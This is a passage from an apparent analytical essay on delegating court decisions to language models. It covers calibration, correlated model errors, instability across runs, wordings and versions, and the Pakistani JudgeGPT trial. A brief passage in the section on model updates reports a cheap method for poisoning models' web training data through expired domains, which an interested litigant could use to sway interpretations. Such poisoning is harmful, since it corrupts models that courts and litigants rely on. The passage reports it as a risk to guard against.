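Broader tests suggest that models' confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where a court would need it most. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on general knowledge, reading and logic. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people, they tended to be most overconfident on the hardest tests and underconfident on easy ones. None of the questions tested law, but if the pattern holds there, a confidence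 threshold would let models decide too many hard cases and send judges too many easy ones.

A court also can't assume that the most accurate model gives the most trustworthy confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 leading models on general questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence instead of asking the model how sure it is. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) compared several ways of doing this for older models that classified European human rights cases. For one model, switching methods left the accuracy score unchanged but cut another standard score from 20.0 to 8.8, which measures how badly confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison for the model and type of case a court had in mind.

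### Deciding only the confident cases

Suppose the model in the appeals example is highly confident in 600 of the 1,000 cases. It affirms all 600, and the court affirmed 570 of them, so the agreement rate for these cases is 95%. Judges decide the other 400. If they decide as the court did, there are 30 disagreements in total, down from 200 when the model decides every case, and the judges hear 60% fewer appeals than if they decided every case themselves.

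But all 30 remaining errors hurt appellants, and no appellant in the automated group wins. A program that affirmed those 600 appeals without reading them would also score 95%. The base rate can therefore make a selective system look more reliable than it is, just as it can for a model that decides every case.

Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, built a selective system and reports that it was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided, but it decided only 14% of the 1,000 cases in the full test set and passed the rest to a human. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of that set. For the rare cases without a violation, the system missed its accuracy target in 46% of the trial runs. It used word frequencies rather than language model outputs, because the language models had scored only a smaller sample. With Opus's own probabilities, almost no cases qualified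 for automatic decision when the required accuracy was 95%.

The threshold depends on how bad an error is. If a wrong ruling costs *E* and a human review costs *R*, Saka shows that the model should decide only when its confidence is above 1 − *R*/*E*. The threshold is 95% if a wrong ruling is 20 times as costly as a review, and 99% if it is 100 times as costly. The formula assumes well-calibrated confidence, and someone has to choose the costs. The court pays for the reviews, while the losing party bears most of the cost of a wrong ruling.

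High thresholds can leave much of the work to people. In Demir's test, when a wrong citation counted ten times as much as an unnecessary check, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less.

Selective decision may also treat groups of people differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a sentencing tool may be less certain about women and people from racialised communities, because its training data represent them poorly. Their cases would then go to an unaided judge more often. Whether that helps or harms them depends on how well the judge decides without the tool.

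### One error in every courtroom

When a judge makes a mistake, other judges may avoid or correct it. Suppose each judge independently has a 10% chance of misreading a new statute on deposits, and a misreading makes a tenant with a good claim lose. If a different judge hears each of 1,000 such tenants, about 100 will lose wrongly. If one model with the same 10% chance hears them all, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that none will lose wrongly and a 10% chance that all 1,000 will.

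Appeals widen the gap between judges who err independently and courts that use the same model. If every loser appeals to three judges who each have an independent 10% chance of error, the majority will be wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), down from 10% at trial. If the appeals court uses the same model as the trial court, it will repeat the trial court's errors and the rate will stay at 10%.

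Economists and computer scientists call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalizing it in 2021. They showed that a shared system can look like the best choice to each institution and still leave society worse off, because the institutions then fail together.

When judges read a statute differently, lawyers notice the conflict and a higher court can settle it. A single model would produce fewer such conflicts, so its error might go unnoticed for longer. But once someone finds that error, it needs only one correction, while the separate mistakes of 100 judges have to be found one at a time.

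If a court used several models, they would tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of general multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong options about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among those options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

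Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit, so the models may have been right to reject them. A litigant who loses before one court's model and appeals to a court that uses a different one faces a similar risk.

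In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) objects that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong answer is especially plausible, people answering independently would also tend to choose it. Human judges' errors are not fully independent either, so the fair comparison is between how often two models make the same mistake and how often two human judges do.

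Demir's results provide some evidence from law. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. When he accepted its answer only if a second model from another company agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%. Requiring agreement removed about half of the errors. In the rest, the second model had chosen the same wrong holding.

### The case against noisy judges

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in their 2021 book *Noise* that variation between judges is itself an injustice. A result should not depend on which judge hears the case or, as a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books puts it, on the judge's mood or the weather. If two people have the same case and only one goes to prison, an acceptable average sentence does not help that person. The same complaint applies to the model in the appeals example, where an average also conceals wrong results for individuals.

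*Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein, 2022) proposes a well-built algorithm as the remedy, arguing that it would have no noise and potentially less bias, but accepts that algorithms can also perpetuate discrimination. The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *the use of algorithms in society* (2023), an essay on the Blog of the APA, describes a study in which an algorithm outperformed judges. The strictest judges were not strict only with the riskiest defendants. If they had been, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people.

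Bail suits this argument unusually well because the algorithm predicts later events, such as a new crime, that researchers can partly check. No later event shows whether an appeals court should have reversed the lower court. The bail algorithm is also a statistical model, so it gives the same defendant the same score every time, whereas a language model can change its answer between runs.

Low noise is still valuable because similar cases get similar outcomes and lawyers can advise clients with more confidence. It also makes errors easier to study, since a researcher who finds an error in one case can expect to find it in every similar case.

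Consistency does not make the decisions right. Suppose 1,000 tenants have the same good claim, and judges whose decisions vary allow 800 of the claims. A model without noise will allow either all 1,000 or none. If it allows all of them, 200 more tenants get the right decision. If it allows none, it treats everyone equally but wrongs 800 more tenants than the judges did. Katz and Zamir likewise consider consistency generally a virtue but discuss its shortcomings.

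### From group data to one litigant

Courts have long faced a version of this problem with scientific witnesses. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) write that "scientists generalize while courts particularize". They separate framework evidence, which describes a general pattern, from diagnostic evidence, which applies the pattern to the person in court. An expert may be well qualified to give framework evidence but unable to give diagnostic evidence. LawNeuro, the website of a research network on law and neuroscience, gives the example of benzene, which can cause leukemia, although it is extremely hard to determine whether it caused a particular worker's illness.

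As *Differential Etiology* explains, a plaintiff in a personal injury case must therefore prove both general causation, meaning that the exposure can cause the disease, and specific causation, meaning that it more likely than not caused her disease. Some American courts have accepted group data as proof of both when exposure more than doubles the risk. If 10 in 100,000 unexposed workers fall ill and 25 in 100,000 exposed workers do, the exposure accounts for 15 of the 25 illnesses, or 60%, so it probably caused any given one of them.

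An agreement rate is framework evidence about a model. The shortcut treats it as diagnostic evidence by inferring that a particular ruling is probably right because 80% of the model's rulings are. But the 80% figure is the same for all 1,000 appeals, including the 200 in which the model and the court disagree, just as the 60% figure is the same for all 25 workers, including the ten who would have fallen ill anyway.

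A narrower group can have a different agreement rate. The court agreed with 87.5% of the model's decisions to affirm. Suppose 100 of those 800 appellants had no lawyer, and the court reversed in 40 of their cases. The agreement rate is then 60% for them and 91% for the rest. An appellant among those 100 also belongs to the two larger groups, so the data alone do not determine whether the figure for her case is 80%, 87.5% or 60%. Researchers could narrow the group further, by type of claim or by court, until too few cases remained to measure agreement.

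One can reply that people can only judge individuals by generalizing from other cases. A judge who disbelieves a witness because his story keeps changing is relying on a generalization about liars. On this view, no evidence is more specific to the individual than a well-calibrated probability based on everything in the file. The reply has force, but it requires calibration within narrow groups of similar cases, and the legal studies so far are too small to test that. A judge can also ask the witness why his story changed, and may learn something that shows the generalization doesn't apply to him.

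### The same question about judges

A model can be better than a judge without being perfect. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, treat human decision-making as an algorithm too and ask whether human or digital algorithms work better. They recommend deciding separately for each use, based on whether a digital system would demonstrably improve on existing practice.

Nobody knows how well courts decide individual cases. A real dispute normally gets one trial, many rulings are never appealed, and the experiments in which many judges decide the same vignette cover only a handful of cases. Litigants do not receive an error rate for their judge, and rejecting a model merely because it cannot guarantee the right ruling in their case would be a double standard.

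Human agreement is a fairer benchmark than perfection. Han and colleagues measured how well people agreed when grading chatbot answers, found an average kappa of 0.801, and compared the models with that figure. A court could do the same by having a second panel decide the 1,000 appeals without knowing the first panel's decisions. If both panels reversed 200 appeals but had only 90 reversals in common, they would agree in 78% of cases and kappa would be about 0.31. The model's kappa of 0.375 would then be slightly higher than the second panel's.

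If the two panels had 180 reversals in common, they would agree in 96% of cases and kappa would be about 0.88, so the model would be far worse. A random sample of a few hundred appeals would be enough to distinguish these two situations. The judges could then reread the cases where the panels agreed and the model disagreed with them, since its mistakes are most likely to be there.

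## Repeated runs, reworded questions and new model versions

An agreement rate describes one model version answering one set of prompts. Suppose two clerks put the tenant's deposit case to ChatGPT a month apart and get opposite answers. The software may have made different random choices, the clerks may have phrased the question differently, or OpenAI may have replaced the model in the meantime. With one answer each, the clerks can't tell which of these happened. A researcher could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and running each combination of wording and model version many times. The invented results below show how many of 100 runs favored the tenant.

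| | First clerk's wording | Second clerk's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 45 |
| New version | 96 | 94 |

With the first wording, the old version departs from its usual answer in 20 runs, so chance alone could explain the clerks' disagreement. With the second wording, the tenant loses in 35 more runs, far too many to be due to chance. In the new version the wording hardly matters, so a finding that models are sensitive to wording may hold for only one version.

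### The same prompt again

Random sampling explains most of the variation between identical runs, but rounding differences can remain even at temperature zero. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded total. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* found that leading models of the time changed their answers to identical questions even at temperature zero. Some reasoning models, including GPT-5, don't let the user set the temperature.

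How much the answers vary depends on the case. GPT-5 matched the answer key in every run of the car accident case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer about 10% of the time on appeals that had divided real judges. Katz and Zamir found much less variation among models' decisions than among people's, so this kind of inconsistency is a weak argument for preferring human judges to models.

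A court could run each case several times and adopt the majority answer. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, if each run independently favors the tenant with probability 0.8, the majority of five runs will favor her 94% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs 99%. But voting only makes the model's usual answer more likely to be adopted, whether or not it is correct. If the landlord ought to win, the chance of a wrong result rises from 80% with one run to 99% with 11.

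Repeated runs also let a user keep asking until the model gives the answer they want. If the model rules for the landlord in 20% of runs, a clerk who wants that result has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). To prevent this, the court would have to fix the number of runs in advance and keep every output.

### The same question in other words

A change in a model's answer is worrying when the rewording leaves the question the same, but some rewording changes the question. The models Katz and Zamir tested, for example, gave different answers when told to follow the law and when told to do justice, which is a reasonable response to two different instructions.

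Repeated runs, reworded questions and new model versions matter particularly for "generative interpretation", which *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes as having a model, instead of a judge, interpret a legal text. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such interpretations are, using 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study of 1,338 people. In one, a crash damages a GPS device, and the question is whether ordinary speakers would call it a car "accessory". The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine ways. They changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or offered two lettered options in either order.

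In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once across the nine wordings. Random sampling did not cause this variation, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers directly.

The models behind that total differed widely. A model that answered "yes" to every question and always chose option A would find the policyholder covered under five of the nine wordings and not covered under the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four in 129 of the 138 disputes and answered "yes" to all 138 in the plain wording, so it was probably following a pattern close to this. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion about coverage under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 disputes, whereas tossing a coin each time would do so in about five. Some of its reversals may come from wordings that would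 confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered.

Still, GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only five of the 138 disputes. In the other 133, a lawyer for either side could have found a wording that produced the answer she wanted. In the 2026 version of their work, Purushothama and colleagues warn that interested parties could exploit this. They also describe a study in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five interpretive questions and found that several models' answers varied considerably with the wording.

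The nine-wording experiment is weak evidence about current models. None of the 15 models tested was a reasoning model, one was a version of GPT-2 from 2019, and the prompt ended with "Final answer is:", which pushed them to answer immediately. A model that first works through the question might handle a double negative correctly. Wording also doesn't always matter. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide the war crimes appeal more like a judge by rewording their prompts, but failed.

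A user of a chat product also doesn't see the whole prompt. The developer places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question, and the product may add the date, details saved from earlier conversations or search results. Two clerks who type identical words can therefore send the model different prompts. The developer can also rewrite its instructions without changing the model. Researchers can avoid much of this by using the API, the interface programs use to send requests to the model, where they write most of the instructions themselves. But they are then testing a somewhat different product from the one a judge opens in a browser.

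### A different model

GPT-5 was one of two models, out of seven in *Silicon Formalism*, with a perfect score in the car accident case. According to the Czech magazine Computertrends, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each. The University of Chicago Law School writes, in its account of Posner's lecture, that AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and without mistake, but this was true only of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

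A court can predict little about a model's score from the company that made it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini have version dates two days apart in April 2025, but o4-mini scored 29 points higher. The four highest-scoring models reason at length before answering, and the three lowest-scoring models don't. Reasoning may be the cause, but this comparison can't establish that because the seven models also differ in many other ways.

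GPT-4.1 could have scored 50% without guessing. If it gave the same answer to a case every time, as a judge who always picks the state of the accident would, running it again would reveal no problem.

Models can also disagree on questions with no answer key. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, summarizes an experiment he ran with Matthew Krzus on five models and 158,388 decisions. A client has agreed to a contract, then gets a better offer. Breaking the contract would leave the client richer even after compensating the other side for its loss. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All the models correctly calculated the point at which breach became profitable, about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. Rizner suggests that the models may reflect different norms about keeping promises.

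Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0. GPT-5 stayed at 100%. A court therefore can't assume that a prompt it has tested on one model will have the same effect on another, or even shift the rate in the same direction.

This experiment concerns advice to a client, and a model that advises against breach might still rule correctly on what a breaching party owes. Rizner also works for Filevine, the legal software company that published the study as a working paper. The experiment is still a useful contrast to the accident case, because better models should come to agree where the law gives one answer, but greater ability alone gives them no reason to agree about whether a profitable breach is acceptable.

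### Changes behind an unchanged name

A new version has different internal numbers because the developer has trained it on different data, in a different way, or both. Users may not notice the change, because developers often offer a general name that always leads to their latest model, alongside dated names for fixed versions. In March 2026, Google switched the name "gemini-pro-latest" from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated* (Jessie, 2026), a post by an executive at a company that sells access to models. Programs that used the general name kept working and silently got the new model, while those that named the old preview stopped working three days later.

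Even a dated model name has not always referred to the same model. In 2025, Google redirected requests for a March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May version.

Updates of this kind could explain part of what Carissa Chen found in her study of legal interpretation. She ran 800,000 queries, an average of about 500 for each combination of question and model. Harvard Law School reports that she concluded answers were inconsistent over time, so the same commercial model might answer the same question differently a few months later. If she requested a model by its general name, the developer may have replaced it in the meantime. If she used a fixed version, the differences would have to come from random sampling or changes in the provider's software. A court could guard against replacement by insisting on a dated version, but that would not address the other two causes.

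Chen also described how outsiders could influence later model versions. She cited work by Google researchers showing that someone could spend as little as $60 on expired web domains, post false material there, and affect what models learn from the web. A company with a large stake in the meaning of one word in its contracts would have a motive to do this.

### Which experiments can still be repeated

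Developers regularly withdraw old versions. The table shows when some of the tested versions stop being available through the developers' ordinary services. The dates for OpenAI's models come from the August 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the company's updated list of November 2026. The Gemini date comes from a notice on Google's developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). The Claude Sonnet 4 date comes from the software company Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, and the Opus 4.1 date comes from a web design firm, SO Websites (2026).

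| Study | Model version | Access ends |
|---|---|---|
| *Judge AI* | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | October 23, 2026 |
| *Judge AI* | GPT-4o, August and November 2024 versions | January 14, 2027 |
| *Silicon Formalism* | Gemini 3 Pro | March 9, 2026 |
| *Silicon Formalism* | o4-mini | October 23, 2026 |
| *Silicon Formalism* | GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 |
| *Silicon Formalism* | GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 |
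| Katz and Zamir's experiments | Claude Sonnet 4 | June 15, 2026 |
| Rizner and Krzus's experiment | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 |
| *Not ready for the bench* | GPT-4 | October 23, 2026, at the latest |

GPT-4o has two rows because OpenAI had released at least three dated versions under that name before *Judge AI* appeared. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but programs could still reach it through the API.

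Other researchers can check a version's rates while it remains available, although random sampling means they won't get the same text. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-5, neither of the two models that made no errors in the accident case will be generally available for such checks. However, OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, sets its own retirement dates.

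Fourteen of the 15 models in *Not ready for the bench* and both Llama 4 models in the accident study are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and keep them. So researchers will be able to repeat the poor results of weak models for years, but not the perfect scores that people cite in favor of delegation.

### Old results and new models

GPT-4.1's 50% result is outdated evidence of what models can do, since GPT-5, with a version date less than four months later, made no errors on the same case. Studies take months to run, write up and publish, so most published failures come from models that developers have already replaced. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran go further and see a clear trend toward error-free formalism.

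One dispute is weak evidence of a trend, and newer models may have learned the accident case from the published article. Other tests, including *JusticeAxis*, cover models released in 2026. The four leading models in *JusticeAxis* usually came closest to the court's decision, and when they missed, it was mostly toward the rigid judgment. Those misses fit a tendency toward formalism, but the results also suggest that newer models can take circumstances into account when the law allows it.

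A good result for one version of a model does not establish that the next version will do as well. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A court that had spent the autumn testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to repeat the tests on GPT-6.1 Sol.

A new model version can also make new errors even when it is more accurate on average. Suppose the old version decides 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one 920. The update may have corrected 20 decisions and spoiled none, or corrected 70 and spoiled 50. In the second case, 50 people would lose a correct result because the court updated its software before their hearing. Two tenants with identical claims could get different rulings if one was heard before the update and the other after it. A change in the law can have the same effect, but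 a legislature announces that change and a court can explain it.

### What a study should record

To make a result reproducible, researchers should publish the full dated version name and the dates of the runs. "GPT-4o" is too vague, and a general name such as "gemini-pro-latest" identifies a model only when paired with a date. They should also report the temperature (if the user can set it), the amount of reasoning allowed, and whether the model could search the web.

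Readers need every prompt in full, including the system prompt and the order of any options, because asking "yes or no" rather than "no or yes" may affect the result. If the researchers tried ten prompts and reported one, readers need the other nine too. They also need every output. With all 400 answers, they can check whether the researchers counted refusals as errors, or whether the mistakes came from one version of the case. Once the model is withdrawn, these records are the only way to re-examine what it did.

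### What a court would need

A court that delegates decisions would need a model version that stays fixed until the court chooses to change it. Developers' notice periods are short by the standards of public administration. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but its notice for the remaining GPT-4o versions is dated October 14, 2026, three months before they shut down. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and its *Model deprecations* lists exactly that for Claude Opus 4.5, with notice on November 23, 2026 and retirement on January 22, 2027. A participant in the Google forum thread complained that Gemini 3 Pro got 11 days' notice, although Google's policy for previews was at least two weeks.

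The court could negotiate a longer period or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The law professor Lawrence Lessig raised a similar idea at the Harvard panel, asking whether the instability comes from how companies deploy models and whether judges need a legal model they can rely on. But an open-weight model may be less accurate. The two in the accident study scored 75% and 50%, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B did much worse than the four leading models in *JusticeAxis*. That Qwen model is small, so a larger one might do better.

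A fixed version also has a fixed training cutoff, so the court would have to supply every later statute and ruling in the prompt. And if someone discovers a serious flaw, the court can't wait for a convenient date to replace the model.

Before any update, the court should run the current and new versions of the model on the same past cases. This takes less work than the first evaluation because staff need to read only the cases in which the decision changed. If 300 randomly chosen cases produce no changes, the update probably changes the decision in fewer than 1% of cases of that kind. The check needs no answer key, but it won't find errors that both versions share.

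The court should run each case several times with each model version, because two single runs can disagree even without an update, and staff could mistake that disagreement for an effect of the new version. The test should also use the court's actual prompts, since Rizner's attorney instruction moved different models in opposite directions.

The retest must not depend on the supplier's tools, because suppliers withdraw those too. For example, OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing system to close on November 30, 2026. A small court may lack the staff to run retests. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for public bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test legal AI independently. Their tests could show which versions are worth considering, but each court would still need to test its own prompts on its own cases.

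For individual rulings, the court should store the model version, the prompt and every run with the case file. A tenant who loses could then ask an expert to rerun her case 100 times on the same version and find out whether she loses in all 100 runs or in only 55. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose the models and prompts they use, and that parties who expect to rely on AI name a "model of record" in their contract. A ten-year contract will probably outlast the model it names, so the parties should also specify in that clause how they will choose the next one.

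## Judges who work with a model

A court can't learn how well its judges will decide with a model's help by testing the model alone, even if it keeps using the version it tested. If the judge makes the final decision, litigants rely on her accuracy after she has seen the model's answer, which depends on how often she follows good advice and notices bad advice.

### The accuracy of an assisted judge

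Suppose a model advises on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the tenant gets her deposit back. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the rate at which the judge keeps correct advice, and *c* the rate at which she corrects wrong advice. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, so

assisted accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge working alone is right 80% of the time. When she sees the model's advice, she keeps 80% of its correct answers and corrects half of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the model is right in 900, and she keeps 720 of those answers. It is wrong in 100, and she corrects 50. She decides 770 cases correctly, or 77%, which is lower than either the model's accuracy or her own without it.

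If she had ignored the model, and her mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, she would have been right in 80% of the cases in each group. In this example, the good advice didn't help her, and the bad advice misled her in 30 cases she would otherwise have decided correctly.

Of her 230 errors, 50 come from over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and 180 from unjustified override (rejecting right advice). A judge who accepted everything would make only 100 errors. Warnings about AI in court mostly concern over-reliance, but when the model is accurate, unjustified override can do more damage. If she accepted 95% of the model's correct answers instead of 80%, her accuracy would be 90.5%, slightly higher than the model's.

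The formula overestimates accuracy for decisions with more than two possible answers, because a judge who rightly rejects an award of $48,000 may replace it with another wrong figure.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan and was still under way when Satterthwaite's UN report mentioned it. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the results in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and connected it to 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, the software finds the ten passages that best match it, adds them to the prompt, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

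Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups. The judges were volunteers and made up about half of the country's trial judges.

| Group | Judges | Training began |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | March 2024 (487 judges), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| JudgeGPT and general training | 180 | February 2025 |
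| General training only | 182 | February 2025 |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. It taught judges which tasks suited JudgeGPT and how to check its answers. The general course covered technology and law but not how to use JudgeGPT.

Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT much more than the general course did. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while judges who took the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. The number of people who used JudgeGPT at least once in a month then fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, or about 15% of those with accounts.

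Judges mostly used the tool to look things up. In nearly 60% of the requests, they asked it to explain a law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the case and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance. One judge described a lawsuit between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The American court policies against delegating decisions are meant to prevent requests like this.

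Targeted training shifted judges' use of JudgeGPT toward editing and summarizing and away from general legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer. The training also appears to have encouraged judges to decide first and then have JudgeGPT carry out the decision.

### The 1,848 additional cases

Courts where a larger share of judges received early access and targeted training resolved more cases in 2024. At the median share, about 20% of a district's judges, the estimated gain is 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Judges with access did not report longer hours or heavier workloads. Appeals per thousand resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

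The increase remained when Mehmood and colleagues left out one region at a time, and it was far larger than the differences they got by reshuffling the treatment at random. Districts with more early users had not already been pulling ahead in previous years.

But this estimate compares districts with many early users to districts with few. It can't compare the three groups in the table, because the court statistics end in December 2024 and both comparison groups started in February 2025. Nobody randomized how many judges in each district volunteered, and that number partly determines how many got early access. A district with enthusiastic judges may also have introduced other reforms that year. Case closures across the country rose by 50% in 2024, so something with a much larger effect than JudgeGPT was changing the figures, and it may not have affected every district equally.

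The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. A gain of 1,848 cases from about four of the 20 judges in an average district is 38.5 extra cases per judge per month, an increase of 33%. From April to August 2024, when nearly all the accounts belonged to the first wave of judges, the platform recorded about 8.5 conversations per account per month. Each conversation would have had to produce more than four additional decisions. That is possible if judges reused one draft order in many similar cases, or if the training itself made them faster, but the mismatch would also be expected if the estimate were too high.

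The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of judges treated in a district, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be only an error in the table, but if the main calculation used the same figures, the paper's interpretation of its estimate of 1,848 would be wrong. An alternative calculation using the logarithm of the number of treated judges also showed an increase, but with much greater uncertainty.

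Mehmood and colleagues listed "productivity" as a primary outcome in the plan they registered before the trial, but not case counts. Their paper matches "productivity" to a survey question about whether judges expected an AI course to make them more productive. They explain that court statistics were not available to them when they registered the plan.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* gives another figure in its headline, a return of $38.50 for each dollar spent. Mehmood and colleagues calculated this by assuming that eight judges with JudgeGPT could replace ten without it, but no court cut its staff. The calculation also depends on the 33% gain and leaves out the labor of building and supporting the tool. The Decoder also reports that most of the gains disappear without the right training. This is true of gains in judges' use of the tool, but nobody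 has tested it for gains in resolved cases, because the judges who received only general training started after the period the statistics cover.

### Faster decisions and correct decisions

No one in the trial checked whether the judges reached the right outcomes, so the trial gives no estimate of *r* or *c*. A withdrawn claim and a murder trial each add one to the number of resolved cases, and a judge can raise that number by taking the quick cases first. The appeals data cover challenges that other judges in the same district courts heard, not appeals to the High Courts, and reversals may take years to appear.

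Mehmood and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare written opinions by the same judge from before and after the course. It preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. This analysis covered only 259 judges, and a more conservative statistical test could not rule out that access made no difference (p = 0.194).

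The judges submitted these opinions as part of the course, so the opinions may not be typical of their work. The grader could also have rewarded polished prose, which the trained judges had learned to produce with a chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs of opinions. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model's choice 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. The model's choices were therefore close to the lawyers', but a better-written opinion can still decide the case wrongly.

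Many judges in the control group also used AI. In the later survey, 55% of them said they were frequent users of generative AI, compared with about 68% of the judges given JudgeGPT and targeted training. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding one tool and a course in courts where many judges already used other AI tools.

The trial is good evidence that training changes how much judges use a model and what they use it for. It is much weaker evidence that courts became faster, and it provides almost no evidence on whether decisions became more accurate.

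### Trials of risk scores

Older research on pretrial risk scores comes closer to measuring accuracy. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. One widely used American tool, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates its scores from nine factors. These tools are simple statistical formulas, not language models, but judges receive the scores while deciding real cases.

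Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and separate three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge uses it. A tool that does well on one question may not do well on the next. They conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override the scores.

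The first field trial, which Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the score in some cases and not in others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial found no clear effect on decisions and no sign of over-reliance. Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later used the same trial to test whether the score made the judges more accurate, and found no significant improvement. They also found that automatically following the tool's recommendations would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judges.

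Part of the explanation may be that the advice was not good enough for judges to gain much by following it. Between a defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not, six pretrial tools in one review gave the first the higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Accuracy is hard to measure even here because of a problem called selective labels. Researchers can see whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases him. If she jails 300 of 1,000 defendants, nobody learns how many of those 300 would not have reoffended.

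A randomized trial can get around this when it compares judges who have the score with judges who don't. Suppose each group handles 1,000 defendants:

| | Released, no new arrest | Released, arrested again | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the score | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| Judges with the score | 605 | 145 | 250 |

Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number, *S*, who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges without the score wrongly detained *S* − 560 people. Judges with the score wrongly detained *S* − 605, which is 45 fewer, but released five more people who were arrested again. The score therefore prevented 40 errors on balance, whatever the value of *S*. This total counts both kinds of error equally, and someone who thinks a new crime is much worse than a needless detention would weigh them differently.

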